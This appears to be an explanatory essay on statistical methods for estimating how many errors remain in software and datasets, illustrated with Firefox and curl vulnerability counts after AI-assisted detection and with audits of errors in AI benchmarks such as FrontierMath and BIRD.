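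The first results from a new detector can't show whether the number of detectable defects has increased or the rate of finding each one has. Suppose the invented team, which had found 83 defects in eight weeks and had an estimated 16 left, gets a new tool and finds 15 defects in week 9 instead of the expected three. The tool may be finding the same 16 defects much faster, or it may have made another 60 detectable while finding each one at the old rate.

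| Week | Expected with no new tool | Same 16 defects, found faster | 60 more findable defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 12.3 |
| 11 | 2.1 | under 0.1 | 9.8 |

By the end of week 9, the product has either about one findable defect left or about 61. In this example, the data from week 10 are enough to tell which, because the two cases are so far apart. A real tool would probably raise both *a* and *b*, and the team would need longer to separate the two effects.

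### Firefox after April

Firefox's counts stayed high, but they are hard to follow through the summer because Mozilla changed how it publishes them. Each publicly listed vulnerability gets an identifier called a CVE. Mozilla used to group many internally found defects under one CVE, and three such groups in Firefox 150 contained 316 defects. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026) lists 42 vulnerabilities for Firefox 152 in June, and Mozilla (2026) listed 63 CVEs, three of them groups, for Firefox 153 in July, but neither number is a count of defects.

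Mozilla announced in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) that every defect would now get its own entry. The counts since then are roughly comparable with those up to April. They come from *Mozilla、「Firefox 161」を正式リリース* (2026), by the Japanese software news site 窓の杜, and from the site's reports on the three previous releases.

| Release | Date | Fixed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
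| Firefox 158 | 13 October | 77 | 窓の杜 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 | 窓の杜 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | 99 | 窓の杜 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | 110 | 窓の杜 |

The totals are 244 for October and 209 for November, excluding the small updates between these releases. Both are about half of April's level and ten times the 2025 average. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) gives the severities for the largest release as 108 high, 52 moderate and 7 low.

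The fall from October to November is weak evidence that defects are running out, because the counts vary so much between releases. The four releases average 113 fixes. A Poisson process with that average would rarely produce a count outside 92 to 134, but two of the four counts fall outside that range. AI probably finds defects in batches, as someone finishes a scan or tries a new model, which would violate the Poisson assumption that defects are found independently.

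The detectors kept changing too. Mozilla credited a researcher at OpenAI with three of the vulnerabilities fixed in July and at least six of those fixed in Firefox 158. The credits don't name a model, but OpenAI develops its own, so a different detector from the one behind April's surge may have found some of these vulnerabilities.

Mozilla's public lists don't give the age of each defect, but a defect that is also present in an older supported version must be at least as old as that version. One of July's three groups contained defects also present in Firefox 115, released in 2023. A second contained defects also present in Firefox 140, released in 2025, and Mozilla listed the third only for the current version. Mozilla was still issuing security fixes for Firefox 115 on 24 November 2026, so old defects were evidently still turning up alongside any new ones.

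Mozilla has claimed that Firefox's defects are finite, but it also wrote in May that "we haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs". Both can be true. Any single version of a program has a finite number of defects, but knowing that doesn't help anyone estimate the number. Firefox also keeps changing. A major release came out every two weeks in October and November, and each can bring new defects. Mozilla plans to have its AI system check changes as programmers make them. If that works, old defects should be removed faster than new code adds more, though the counts so far can't confirm this.

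### The age of newly found defects

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposed another way to tell whether defects are running out, which is to track how long each newly found vulnerability had been in the code. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps thirty billion installations. Programmers add defects all the time, so the hidden ones are a mixture of old and new. If a tool can find nearly all of them, it should soon clear out the old ones, and after that, people should find only recent mistakes.

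In July 2025, *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2025) put the median age of curl's vulnerabilities at about six years, down from seven, and the average at about eight. Good AI-assisted reports began to arrive around March 2026. One vulnerability from 2026 had been in the code for 24.97 years, a record for the project, according to Stenberg's social media account, bagder. In April 2026, the average and median ages in Stenberg's graphs had not started to fall, and neither had the number of ordinary bug fixes. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but warned that one project is a weak basis for statistics.

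April was too early for this test to show much. Suppose programmers add ten vulnerabilities a year and people find each one at a rate of one eighth a year. In the long run, 80 vulnerabilities will be hidden at any time, people will find ten a year, and the average age at discovery will be eight years. Now suppose a new detector makes the search eight times as fast.

| Years after the new detector | Found per year | Average age of new finds |
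|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 36 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 19 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 13 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Long run | 10 | 1.0 |

After a year, the detector has found 63 percent of the old vulnerabilities, but the average age of new finds has hardly changed because most still come from the old stock, and those are now a year older. The discovery rate falls much sooner. Stenberg plotted the average age of every vulnerability ever found, which changes even more slowly. Curl had 188 vulnerabilities by the end of April. If their average age was eight years and the next 50 were all one year old, the overall average would fall only to 6.5. Plotting only the latest finds would show the change earlier.

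Age has the advantage of depending much less on effort than the discovery rate does. Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so they could rest. The table shows the releases before and after the pause, using figures from Stenberg's April post and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. The June figures follow from the running totals.

| Curl release | Days since previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Other bug fixes per day |
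|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 (April) | 49 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 8.21.0 (June) | 56 | 18 | 4.7 |
| 8.22.0 (September) | 70 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 8.23.0 (October) | 42 | 22 | not given |

The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for part of the period, so someone who saw only the first three releases might have thought that vulnerabilities were running out. The next release had the most of any. The pause would have had little effect on the age of the vulnerabilities people did report.

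The pace of bug fixes was also misleading. It fell for two releases, but according to Stenberg's November post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project had merged over 200 fixes in little more than three weeks, about nine a day.

By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The previous record for a whole year was 24, set in 2016, partly because of a security audit. In April, Stenberg had expected close to 50 for the year if the trend continued. His forecast was much too low even though it already allowed for the new detectors.

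New detectors may partly explain why. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reported that the project had so far confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

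They had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. This makes the 81 more striking but would make a later fall harder to interpret, because *a* depends on the definition of a defect as well as on the detector. Stenberg adds that AI tools tend to report problems no user has run into, so a curve fitted to users' reports would probably never have included them.

Defect ages can mislead in two ways. A detector that makes more old defects findable will keep the average age high even while the total falls. A team that runs its detector mainly on new code, as Mozilla plans to do by scanning each change, will find young defects whether or not the old ones are gone. Ages are therefore most informative when people search old and new code equally hard.

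### Models that allow for a change

A change-point model lets the parameters of a growth model change at a particular time, *τ*. Before then the curve is the usual one, with values *a*₁ and *b*₁. Afterwards the expected number found is

*m*(*t*) = *m*(*τ*) + (*a*₂ − *m*(*τ*)) × (1 − e^(−*b*₂(*t* − *τ*)))

This is a new Goel–Okumoto curve that starts with the defects still unfound at time *τ*. If *a*₂ equals *a*₁, the curve describes a faster search for the same defects, and if *a*₂ is larger, it describes a wider search. If the team knows when it switched detectors, it can use that date as *τ*. Otherwise a computer can try every possible date and keep the one that makes the record most probable.

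These models can't predict the change, though they can correct the fit afterward. The formula for the period before *τ* contains only *a*₁ and *b*₁, so the counts from that period are equally probable whatever *a*₂ and *b*₂ are. No analysis of Firefox's 2025 fixes could have revealed what Mythos Preview would find. A forecaster could have assumed that a better AI model was coming and guessed its effect, but would have had to base the guess on knowledge of AI progress.

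After the detector changes, the team still has to wait for more data before it can estimate how many defects remain. A single month's count of 423 could mean that there were 500 findable defects and the detector found 85 percent of them, or that there were 5,000 and it found 8.5 percent. At the same rates, the team should find about 65 defects the next month in the first case and 387 in the second. The autumn counts seem to rule out the first case, unless most of those defects came from new code or newer detectors, which is possible. Each new detector adds at least one more unknown and restarts the wait for a clear decline in discoveries. OpenBSD's record took more than five years to show such a decline, while Firefox's detectors changed at least twice between February and April.

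Before relying on a new detector, a team can test it on known defects. Anthropic did this with Firefox, giving Opus 4.6 old versions of the code to see whether it could find vulnerabilities that people had since reported. It found a high percentage, although Anthropic cautions that some of them may have been in the model's training data. Such a test helps estimate *b* for the kinds of defect that earlier methods could find, but it can't measure how many other defects the new detector will be able to find.

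A team can also keep the old detector running and record which detector found each defect. Mozilla's fuzzers, for example, were still running in April. The team could then plot a separate curve for each detector, so that the arrival of a better one would not look like a sudden decline in the product's quality.

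## Can remaining errors be estimated without assuming a curve?

A team that records who found each error can estimate how many remain without fitting a discovery curve. If reviewers working separately keep finding the same errors, they have probably found most of them. If they mostly find different ones, many probably remain. This approach doesn't need dates or a falling discovery rate, but more than one person must have the chance to find each error. If the team corrects an error before the other reviewers have looked, it can't tell whether they would have found it too.

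Several methods use this idea or avoid curves in some other way. They don't all estimate the same thing.

| Method | What the team must know | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture | Which errors each reviewer found | A count: all findable errors |
| Chao's lower bound | How many errors people reported once, and how many twice | A count: the minimum number of errors |
| Error seeding | How many planted errors the reviewers found | A count: all real errors |
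| Good–Turing | The number of singletons and of reports | A probability: that the next report is new |
| Worst-case bound | The initial number of defects and the hours of use | A rate: the highest expected failure rate |
| Switch estimator | Every reviewer's vote on each item | A count: all errors, allowing for false alarms |

### Two reviewers and their overlap

Suppose two reviewers check the same dataset separately. One finds 80 errors and the other finds 60, and 40 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 80, which is half. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the 60 are half of the total, so there are 120. Together the two found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different errors, which leaves 20 that neither found.

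With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two reviewers' counts and *m* for the overlap, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Biologists use this formula to estimate animal populations, in a method called capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked. When the method is used on errors, the two reviewers don't have to be equally good, but they must work independently, and the errors one finds must be no easier than average for the other to find.

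The estimate is fairly sensitive to the overlap. If the reviewers had 36 errors in common, the estimated total would be 133, and with 44 it would be 109. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the example is 105 to 135.

A bigger problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same hard cases. If the dataset contained another 100 errors that look right to both reviewers, the counts would still be 80, 60 and 40, and the estimated total would still be 120, but 120 errors would remain instead of 20. Missing the same errors makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers look for different things, such as arithmetic and wording, because they will then have few errors in common. Poor matching also makes it too high. If the team fails to match 8 of the 40 shared errors, it will estimate a total of 150, with 42 remaining.

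In practice, estimates more often seem to be too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method on requirements documents with known defects, including a 17-page description of a cash machine that contained 29. The inspectors were software professionals at NASA. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Some of the documents were NASA's own, and their known defects were those found later in development. If any defects in those documents were still hidden, the true shortfall was larger.

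In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of defects. Their readers looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a document. The estimate improved when the researchers separated easy mistakes from hard ones, based on how many readers had found each.

When there are four or more reviewers, Briand and colleagues recommend a model in which some errors are harder to find than others, fitted by a method called the jackknife. The simplest jackknife multiplies the number of errors that only one of *k* reviewers found by (*k* − 1)/*k*, then adds the result to the total number found. If four reviewers find 100 different errors between them, including 40 that only one reviewer found, the estimated total is 100 + 40 × ¾ = 130.

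Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, report that even this model's estimates are occasionally far too high or far too low, which makes any single estimate hard to trust. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used documents from a student project and found that estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two. A review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations favored the same jackknife model, but called for more practical experience with these methods.

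### A comparison with a growth curve

In *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared capture–recapture with a growth curve on 46,434 reports from 218 tasks. The reports came from a Chinese company that pays members of the public to test apps. They treated each batch of eight reports as a separate catch and estimated the total number of bugs as the reports came in. The table shows the median error. The last column shows the error from ignoring the reports and always guessing the typical total for such tasks.

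| Share of reports received | Capture–recapture | Growth curve | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −29% | −50% | −26% |
| 25% | −11% | −24% | −26% |
| 50% | −4% | −14% | −26% |
| 75% | 0% | −12% | −26% |

Capture–recapture was clearly more accurate than the curve, though early on it was no better than the fixed guess. Results varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points at the halfway mark. The "true" total was only the number of bugs found by the end of each task, so a forecast could count as perfect even if half the bugs were never found. The test shows that overlap can predict how many bugs the same crowd will go on to find, which is fewer than the app contains.

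### When nobody can match the errors

Sometimes a team knows how many defects two inspectors found but can't tell which ones were the same. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the counts alone can be enough if the inspectors check many items. An item with more defects than usual will tend to raise both inspectors' counts, and the better the inspectors are, the more closely their counts will rise and fall together. The estimated number of defects per item is

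average count of inspector 1 × average count of inspector 2 ÷ covariance of the counts

where the covariance measures how closely the counts move together. If items have ten defects on average and the inspectors find 40 and 70 percent of them, the average counts are 4 and 7 and the expected covariance is 2.8, so the formula gives 28 ÷ 2.8 = 10.

This method needs much more data than matching does. In simulations of this example, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 defects with 100 items and still 1.0 with 500. The method also assumes that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution. If some items have many more defects than that distribution would produce, the covariance is larger and the estimate is too low.

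### Chao's lower bound

With many reviewers or users, counting how many times people reported each error is often easier than comparing lists. The statistician Anne Chao showed how to estimate the minimum total number of errors from three numbers: the number of distinct errors found, the number reported once (*f*₁) and the number reported twice (*f*₂).

minimum total = distinct errors found + *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂)

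Suppose people have reported 150 distinct errors, 60 of them once and 30 twice. Then at least 60² ÷ (2 × 30) = 60 errors are still unreported, and the total is at least 210.

To see why, suppose that reports of each error arrive as a Poisson process, averaging *μ* reports per error. An error then has probability e^(−*μ*) of getting no reports, *μ*e^(−*μ*) of getting one and ½*μ*²e^(−*μ*) of getting two. If *μ* is the same for every error, the expected number of errors with no reports is exactly *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂). If *μ* varies, the expected number must be larger than this, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

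If all errors in the example were equally easy to find, *μ* would have to be 1 to produce 60 errors reported once and 30 reported twice. Only about 13 errors would then have three or more reports, but 60 do. The errors evidently differ a lot in how easy they are to find, so the true total is probably well above 210.

Chance can still push the calculated minimum above the true total. In the example, an approximate 95 percent interval for the bound runs from 180 to 265. The bound also requires people to keep searching in the same way. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing by treating the paths that inputs take through a program as species. In one test, a fuzzer called AFL ran on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 singletons and 70 paths taken twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. The estimate after 24 hours is about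 5,200, which was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths after a week. The 12-hour estimate was probably high because AFL bases new inputs on earlier ones that took new paths, so its search keeps changing.

### Planting errors on purpose

A team can measure how good its reviewers are by planting errors and counting how many they find. According to Briand and colleagues, Mills was the first to propose this method, called error seeding, for software. Suppose a team plants 50 wrong answers in a dataset, and the reviewers find 40 of them, or 80 percent, along with 120 real errors. If they also found 80 percent of the real errors, there were 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150 in total, so 30 remain.

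Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' detection rate. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent, which would put the total between 135 and 179.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. John Musa and his coauthors argued that they are much easier to find, and *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) provides evidence from fuzzing. It tested eight fuzzers on 16 programs, using more than 733,000 hours of processor time, and found that planted bugs were easier to find than real ones, judged by median discovery time. Someone who invents a wrong answer will probably make it obviously wrong, while a real error that survived review must have looked plausible to somebody. If the reviewers in the example found 80 percent of the planted errors but only 60 percent of the real ones, there were 200 real errors and 80 remain.

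One remedy is to plant real errors from the past, much as Anthropic did in its test on old versions of Firefox. But people have already found those errors, so they may still be easier to find than undiscovered ones. The team must also record every error it plants and remove them all afterwards.

### Will the next report be new?

I. J. Good published another way to use singletons in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

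chance that the next report is new = singletons ÷ reports

If the 150 errors in the earlier example came from 400 reports, the chance that the next report concerns an error nobody has reported before is 60/400, or 15 percent.

If we pick one of the 400 reports at random and treat it as the last to arrive, it would have been new if none of the other 399 described the same error. This is true of the 60 singletons, so a report that follows 399 others has about a 15 percent chance of being new. The next report follows 400, so its chance is very slightly lower.

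This probability doesn't determine the number of remaining errors. A 15 percent chance could come from a few dozen unreported errors that people run into fairly often or from thousands that they run into very rarely.

Böhme uses the estimate to help decide when to stop fuzzing. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and had 447 singletons, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and had only 95 singletons, so the chance was less than 1 in a million. At that rate, it would find a new path about every 15 minutes. The time since the last new path is a much less reliable guide. It was 18 minutes after 12 hours of fuzzing and only 31 seconds after 24 hours, although new paths had become rarer.

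None of the inputs crashed the library. An input that reveals a new kind of crash must take a new path, so the chance of finding a crash with the next input is no higher than the chance of finding a new path. This bound applies only to inputs that AFL can produce, not to the chance that a user will find a crash, because people don't open random files.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the same formula to reports from users testing a product before release. They argue that a company should care more about this probability than about the number of defects, since one defect on the sign-in screen affects more people than ten in a rarely used menu.

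The paper calls singletons (defects reported only once) divided by reports an upper bound, but this holds only on average. In one simulation, a product had 20 equally common defects. In samples of 25 reports, the formula gave 29.3 percent on average, while the true chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 27.7 percent. The formula's result was at least as high as the true chance in only 53 percent of the samples. This rose to 57 percent with 50 reports and 89 percent with 100. As the paper acknowledges, a company that wants a guarantee needs to add a safety margin. Small samples can be especially misleading. If five people report one defect and five report another, there are no singletons, so the estimated risk is zero.

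The 15 percent figure applies only to users who have something to report. Every user in the simulation runs into exactly one defect, but most users of a real product may have no trouble. If 400 reports came from 4,000 users, with at most one report each, the chance that the next user will meet an unseen defect is 60/4,000, or 1.5 percent.

Fixing a defect can expose others that it had hidden, and the singletons contain no information about these. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that hidden defects need no separate treatment, because a defect behind another one can't affect more people than the one in front. But the one in front may be common and well known. If half the users of a payroll program crash on the overtime screen, fixing that crash may expose those users to defects that nobody could have reached before. The paper states that its estimate applies to the software as it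 stands, but companies usually fix the known defects before they ship.

Public bug lists are unsuitable for this method because people rarely report a defect that is already on the list. Most defects there are therefore singletons, meaning they have only one report, regardless of how many users they affected. Automatic crash reports are much better because they record how many users each defect affected.

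### A worst case for the failure rate

A team with a rough idea of how many defects a product started with can put a ceiling on its expected failure rate without knowing anything about the individual defects. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, showed that after *T* hours of use, a product that started with *N* defects has an expected failure rate of at most

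*N* ÷ (e*T*)

If a defect causes failures at a rate of *λ* per hour and someone fixes it at the first failure, the chance that it remains after *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). On average, it therefore contributes *λ*e^(−*λT*) to the failure rate from then on. A defect that causes frequent failures has almost certainly been fixed by then, and one that causes rare failures adds little to the failure rate, so the largest expected contribution comes from a defect in between, as the figures for *T* = 1,000 hours show.

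| Defect causes a failure once every | Chance it survives 1,000 hours | Expected failures in the next 1,000 hours, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 0.37 |
| 250 hours | 2% | 0.07 |
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

Setting the derivative of *λ*e^(−*λT*) to zero shows that a defect contributes most when *λ* = 1/*T*, and its contribution is then 1/(e*T*). *N* defects can therefore contribute at most *N*/(e*T*). A product that started with 100 defects and has run for 1,000 hours should fail at most about 37 times per 1,000 hours on average, or once every 27 hours.

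The actual rate can exceed this ceiling because the number of survivors varies. If all 100 defects had the worst possible rate, about 37 would survive, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the actual rate would exceed the ceiling roughly half the time. Real defects have a mixture of rates, so most products should do much better. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, a later paper by Bishop and Bloomfield, gives a less pessimistic figure by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution.

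The formula can also give the amount of testing needed to reach a target. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) calculates that a 90 percent chance of a year without failure requires up to 10*N*/e years of earlier use. For a product with ten defects that is 37 years, though a thousand machines could accumulate it in two weeks. If a defect causes *d* failures before someone fixes it, the ceiling is *d* times as high.

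The weak point is *N*, which the formula doesn't supply. If a team uses Chao's minimum for *N*, the result is no longer a ceiling, because the real number may be larger. The formula also assumes that people will use the product the same way after testing as during it. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a small program with two branches of equal length. Testers ran one branch 99 percent of the time, but customers then used both equally. Under Bishop's assumptions about where defects lie, this change raises the ceiling 17-fold.

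### Reviewers who raise false alarms

The discussion so far has assumed that every reported error is real. But reviewers also flag correct items, and *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (Chung, Krishnan and Kraska, 2016) shows that even a few of these false alarms can ruin an estimate.

They first tried the most obvious method, checking a random sample perfectly and scaling up the result. Their example was a list of 858 restaurants, some of them listed twice under slightly different names. The list has 367,653 possible pairs, of which 106 were duplicates. A 2 percent sample contains about 7,300 pairs but only two duplicates on average, and each one found adds 50 to the estimate. About one sample in eight would contain no duplicates, giving an estimate of zero. Four samples gave widely different estimates.

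Checking a sample perfectly is also hard. In a second trial, a program set aside the pairs that were obviously the same or obviously different, leaving 1,264. Chung and colleagues drew four samples of 100 from these and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. As more workers voted, the average estimate moved further from the truth, because later votes removed early false alarms that had inflated it.

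This objection is strong when errors are rare, but sampling works better when they are common. If 5 percent of items are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 errors, give or take 14, which is precise enough for many purposes. The team still needs a reliable way to check those 1,000 items.

The next attempt used a formula by Chao and Lee that takes the number of distinct errors found and divides it by one minus the Good–Turing estimate. In a simulation, 100 of 1,000 pairs were duplicates. Workers completed 100 tasks of 20 random pairs each and recognized 90 percent of the duplicates they saw.

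| | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct pairs flagged | 83 | 102 |
| Flagged exactly once | 30 | 46 |
| Total flags | 180 | 208 |
| Estimated duplicates | 100 | 131 |
| Actual duplicates | 100 | 100 |

The workers wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the good pairs they saw, but this raised the estimate by almost a third. False alarms inflate the count of errors found. They also tend to be singletons, pairs flagged by only one worker, because two workers rarely make the same random mistake. The more singletons there are, the more undiscovered errors the formula estimates, and it can't distinguish a hard duplicate that the other workers missed from a good pair that one worker got wrong.

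Chung and colleagues tried ignoring errors flagged only once and using those flagged twice in their place. This helps if false alarms are scattered evenly, but several workers sometimes wrongly flag the same pair, and nobody knows in advance how many flags to ignore.

### Counting changes in the majority vote

Their better solution was to estimate how often the majority verdict on each record would still change. It works like this:

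1. Every record starts with the verdict "correct". Workers vote one at a time on randomly chosen records.
2. The verdict switches if the first vote is "wrong", and again whenever later votes produce a tie. Suppose the votes on a record are wrong, wrong, right, right. The first vote switches the verdict to "wrong", the next two leave it there, and the fourth produces a tie and switches it back.
3. A new switch counts as a singleton. Each later vote that leaves the verdict alone counts as another sighting of the same switch.
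4. The Chao and Lee formula then estimates the total number of switches that unlimited voting would produce. Subtracting those that have already happened gives the number still to come.
5. If the number of records with the verdict "wrong" has been rising, the method adds the expected switches to "wrong". If it has been falling, the method subtracts the expected switches to "correct".

A single false alarm has less effect here because later voters usually overrule it. Chung and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with known correct answers, paying workers three cents for every ten records.

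| Dataset | Records checked | Actual errors | Workers' mistakes | Switch estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1,264 pairs | 12 | Mostly false alarms | Close to the truth, and sooner than the majority vote |
| Products | 13,022 pairs | 607 | Mostly missed duplicates | The most accurate of the methods tried |
| Addresses | 1,000 addresses | 90 | Both kinds | Too high at first, then close to the truth |

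The method that ignored singletons failed on the restaurant data. On the product data, its estimates were reasonably good for about 1,200 tasks and then became much too high, because several workers had made the same mistakes on a few difficult pairs. But in simulations without false alarms, the ordinary Chao and Lee formula did better than the switch estimator.

The amount of work it needed was also reasonable. On the restaurant data, it gave good estimates after about as many tasks as it would take to have three workers check every record in a sample.

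The automatic filter needs checking too. It left the workers only 12 of the 106 restaurant duplicates, and nobody would have noticed any mistakes it made with the other pairs. Chung and colleagues suggest sending about 10 percent of the work to records the filter did not select. A team whose reviewers see only the items a program flags could do the same.

The switch estimator assumes that most reviewers will eventually be right about every record. If most of them make the same mistake, as they might with the earlier question about the days from 3 March to 3 April, the majority will approve the wrong answer, and more votes will only make it look more certain. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't estimate very hard errors like this. They suggest that several programs could vote in place of people, but AI models may well make the same mistakes, and then their agreement would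 be poor evidence that an answer is right.

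## What do the records of errors found in approved AI datasets show?

Most public records of errors found after approval come from test sets, the questions and stored answers that researchers use to measure AI models. Companies rarely publish their training data, let alone a list of its errors. In 2024, however, OpenAI reported that a model trained to criticize answers had found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

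Test sets are a reasonable stand-in for training data because their items are similar and can contain the same kinds of errors. But after release, more people look for errors in a test set than in a training set. A developer whose model does badly on a well-known test has a reason to check the stored answers, whereas a wrong answer in a training set doesn't lower anyone's place on a leaderboard. Errors in training data are therefore probably found more slowly.

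### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts checked each one for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the dataset in November 2024 in *FrontierMath*. They reported that reviewers had checked a random subsample a second time and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting.

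Eleven months later, little seemed to have changed. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the organization knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and assumed 10 percent to be cautious. (The post gives the original estimate as 7 percent, not 1 in 20.)

Epoch AI then began an AI-assisted review. A notice dated 11 May 2026 in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI released a corrected version a month later. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350. The share was similar in the main set (128 of 300) and the hardest tier (19 of 50). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical"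 and reports that models scored higher on the new version but ranked in much the same order.

The most likely explanation for the gap between 5 and 42 percent is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. Luck can't explain it. If 42 percent of the problems were already wrong in 2024 and the reviewers could spot every error, even a sample of 20 problems would have contained about eight errors on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would have been about 3 in 10,000. The dataset has grown since then, so the original share may have been lower. If it was the same, the reviewers caught about one in eight errors. Random sampling makes the checked items typical of the dataset, but it doesn't help reviewers find errors they can't recognize.

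### Five audits of one dataset

BIRD tests whether a model can translate a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each item contains a question, a "gold" query that a person wrote, and often a hint about the data. A model passes an item if its query returns the same result as the gold query.

Audits of these items have found very different numbers of errors. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) list several earlier audits in *SALUS* and add their own check of 200 random items. The NL2SQL-BUGs project had found 106 errors in the development set of 1,534 items, while Yang and colleagues had found 768. Two other audits covered Mini-Dev, a selection of about 500 items from the same set. Arcwise did the first, according to *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Jin and colleagues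 did the second for *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), confirming nearly everything Arcwise had flagged and finding many more errors.

| Auditor | Part of BIRD | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | Development set | 6.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Development set | 50.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | 200 items from the development set | 34% |
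| Arcwise | Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Mini-Dev | 52.8% |

A blog post by ddkang, with the same title as Jin and colleagues' paper, describes the audit. An AI agent wrote a report on every item, and SQL experts judged everything it flagged. The experts then searched the unflagged items for the kinds of mistake they had already seen. They could have missed an unusual mistake that the agent also missed, so even 52.8 percent may be too low by the auditors' own standard.

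Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. One item asks for the hair color of the human superhero who is 185 cm tall. Several superheroes fit, so the gold query returns more than one answer. Zhou and colleagues count this as an error, but an auditor who checked only whether the query matches the wording of the question might not. Most of the errors they found are less debatable. In their full hand-checked collection, which adds known errors to the random sample, 134 of the 166 faulty items had a gold query that didn't answer the question.

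### Correcting for the checker's own mistakes

Zhou and colleagues built an automatic checker to cover the whole development set. Four AI models each write a query for every item. A program then compares these queries with each other and with the gold query to determine whether to flag the item. The checker raises false alarms and misses some errors, so the share of items it flags isn't the actual error rate.

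Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Zhou and colleagues borrowed their solution, the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the checker flags a share *s* of the wrong items and a share *f* of the correct ones. If a share *e* of all items is wrong, the checker should flag

*s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

of the dataset. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

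The BIRD team released a revised development set in November 2025, and the checker flagged 37.2 percent of it. On the 200 items people had checked by hand, it flagged 86 percent of the wrong ones and 9 percent of the correct ones. Correcting for these rates, the estimated share of wrong items is (0.372 − 0.09) ÷ (0.86 − 0.09), or about 37 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 43 percent. The correction barely changed the figure because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The correction lowered the figure for the previous version from 42.8 to 39 percent.

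Running the checker on all 1,534 items added little precision. For the older version, the interval is about 13 points wide using the 200 hand-checked items alone and about 12 points wide using the corrected estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from measuring *s* and *f* on so few items.

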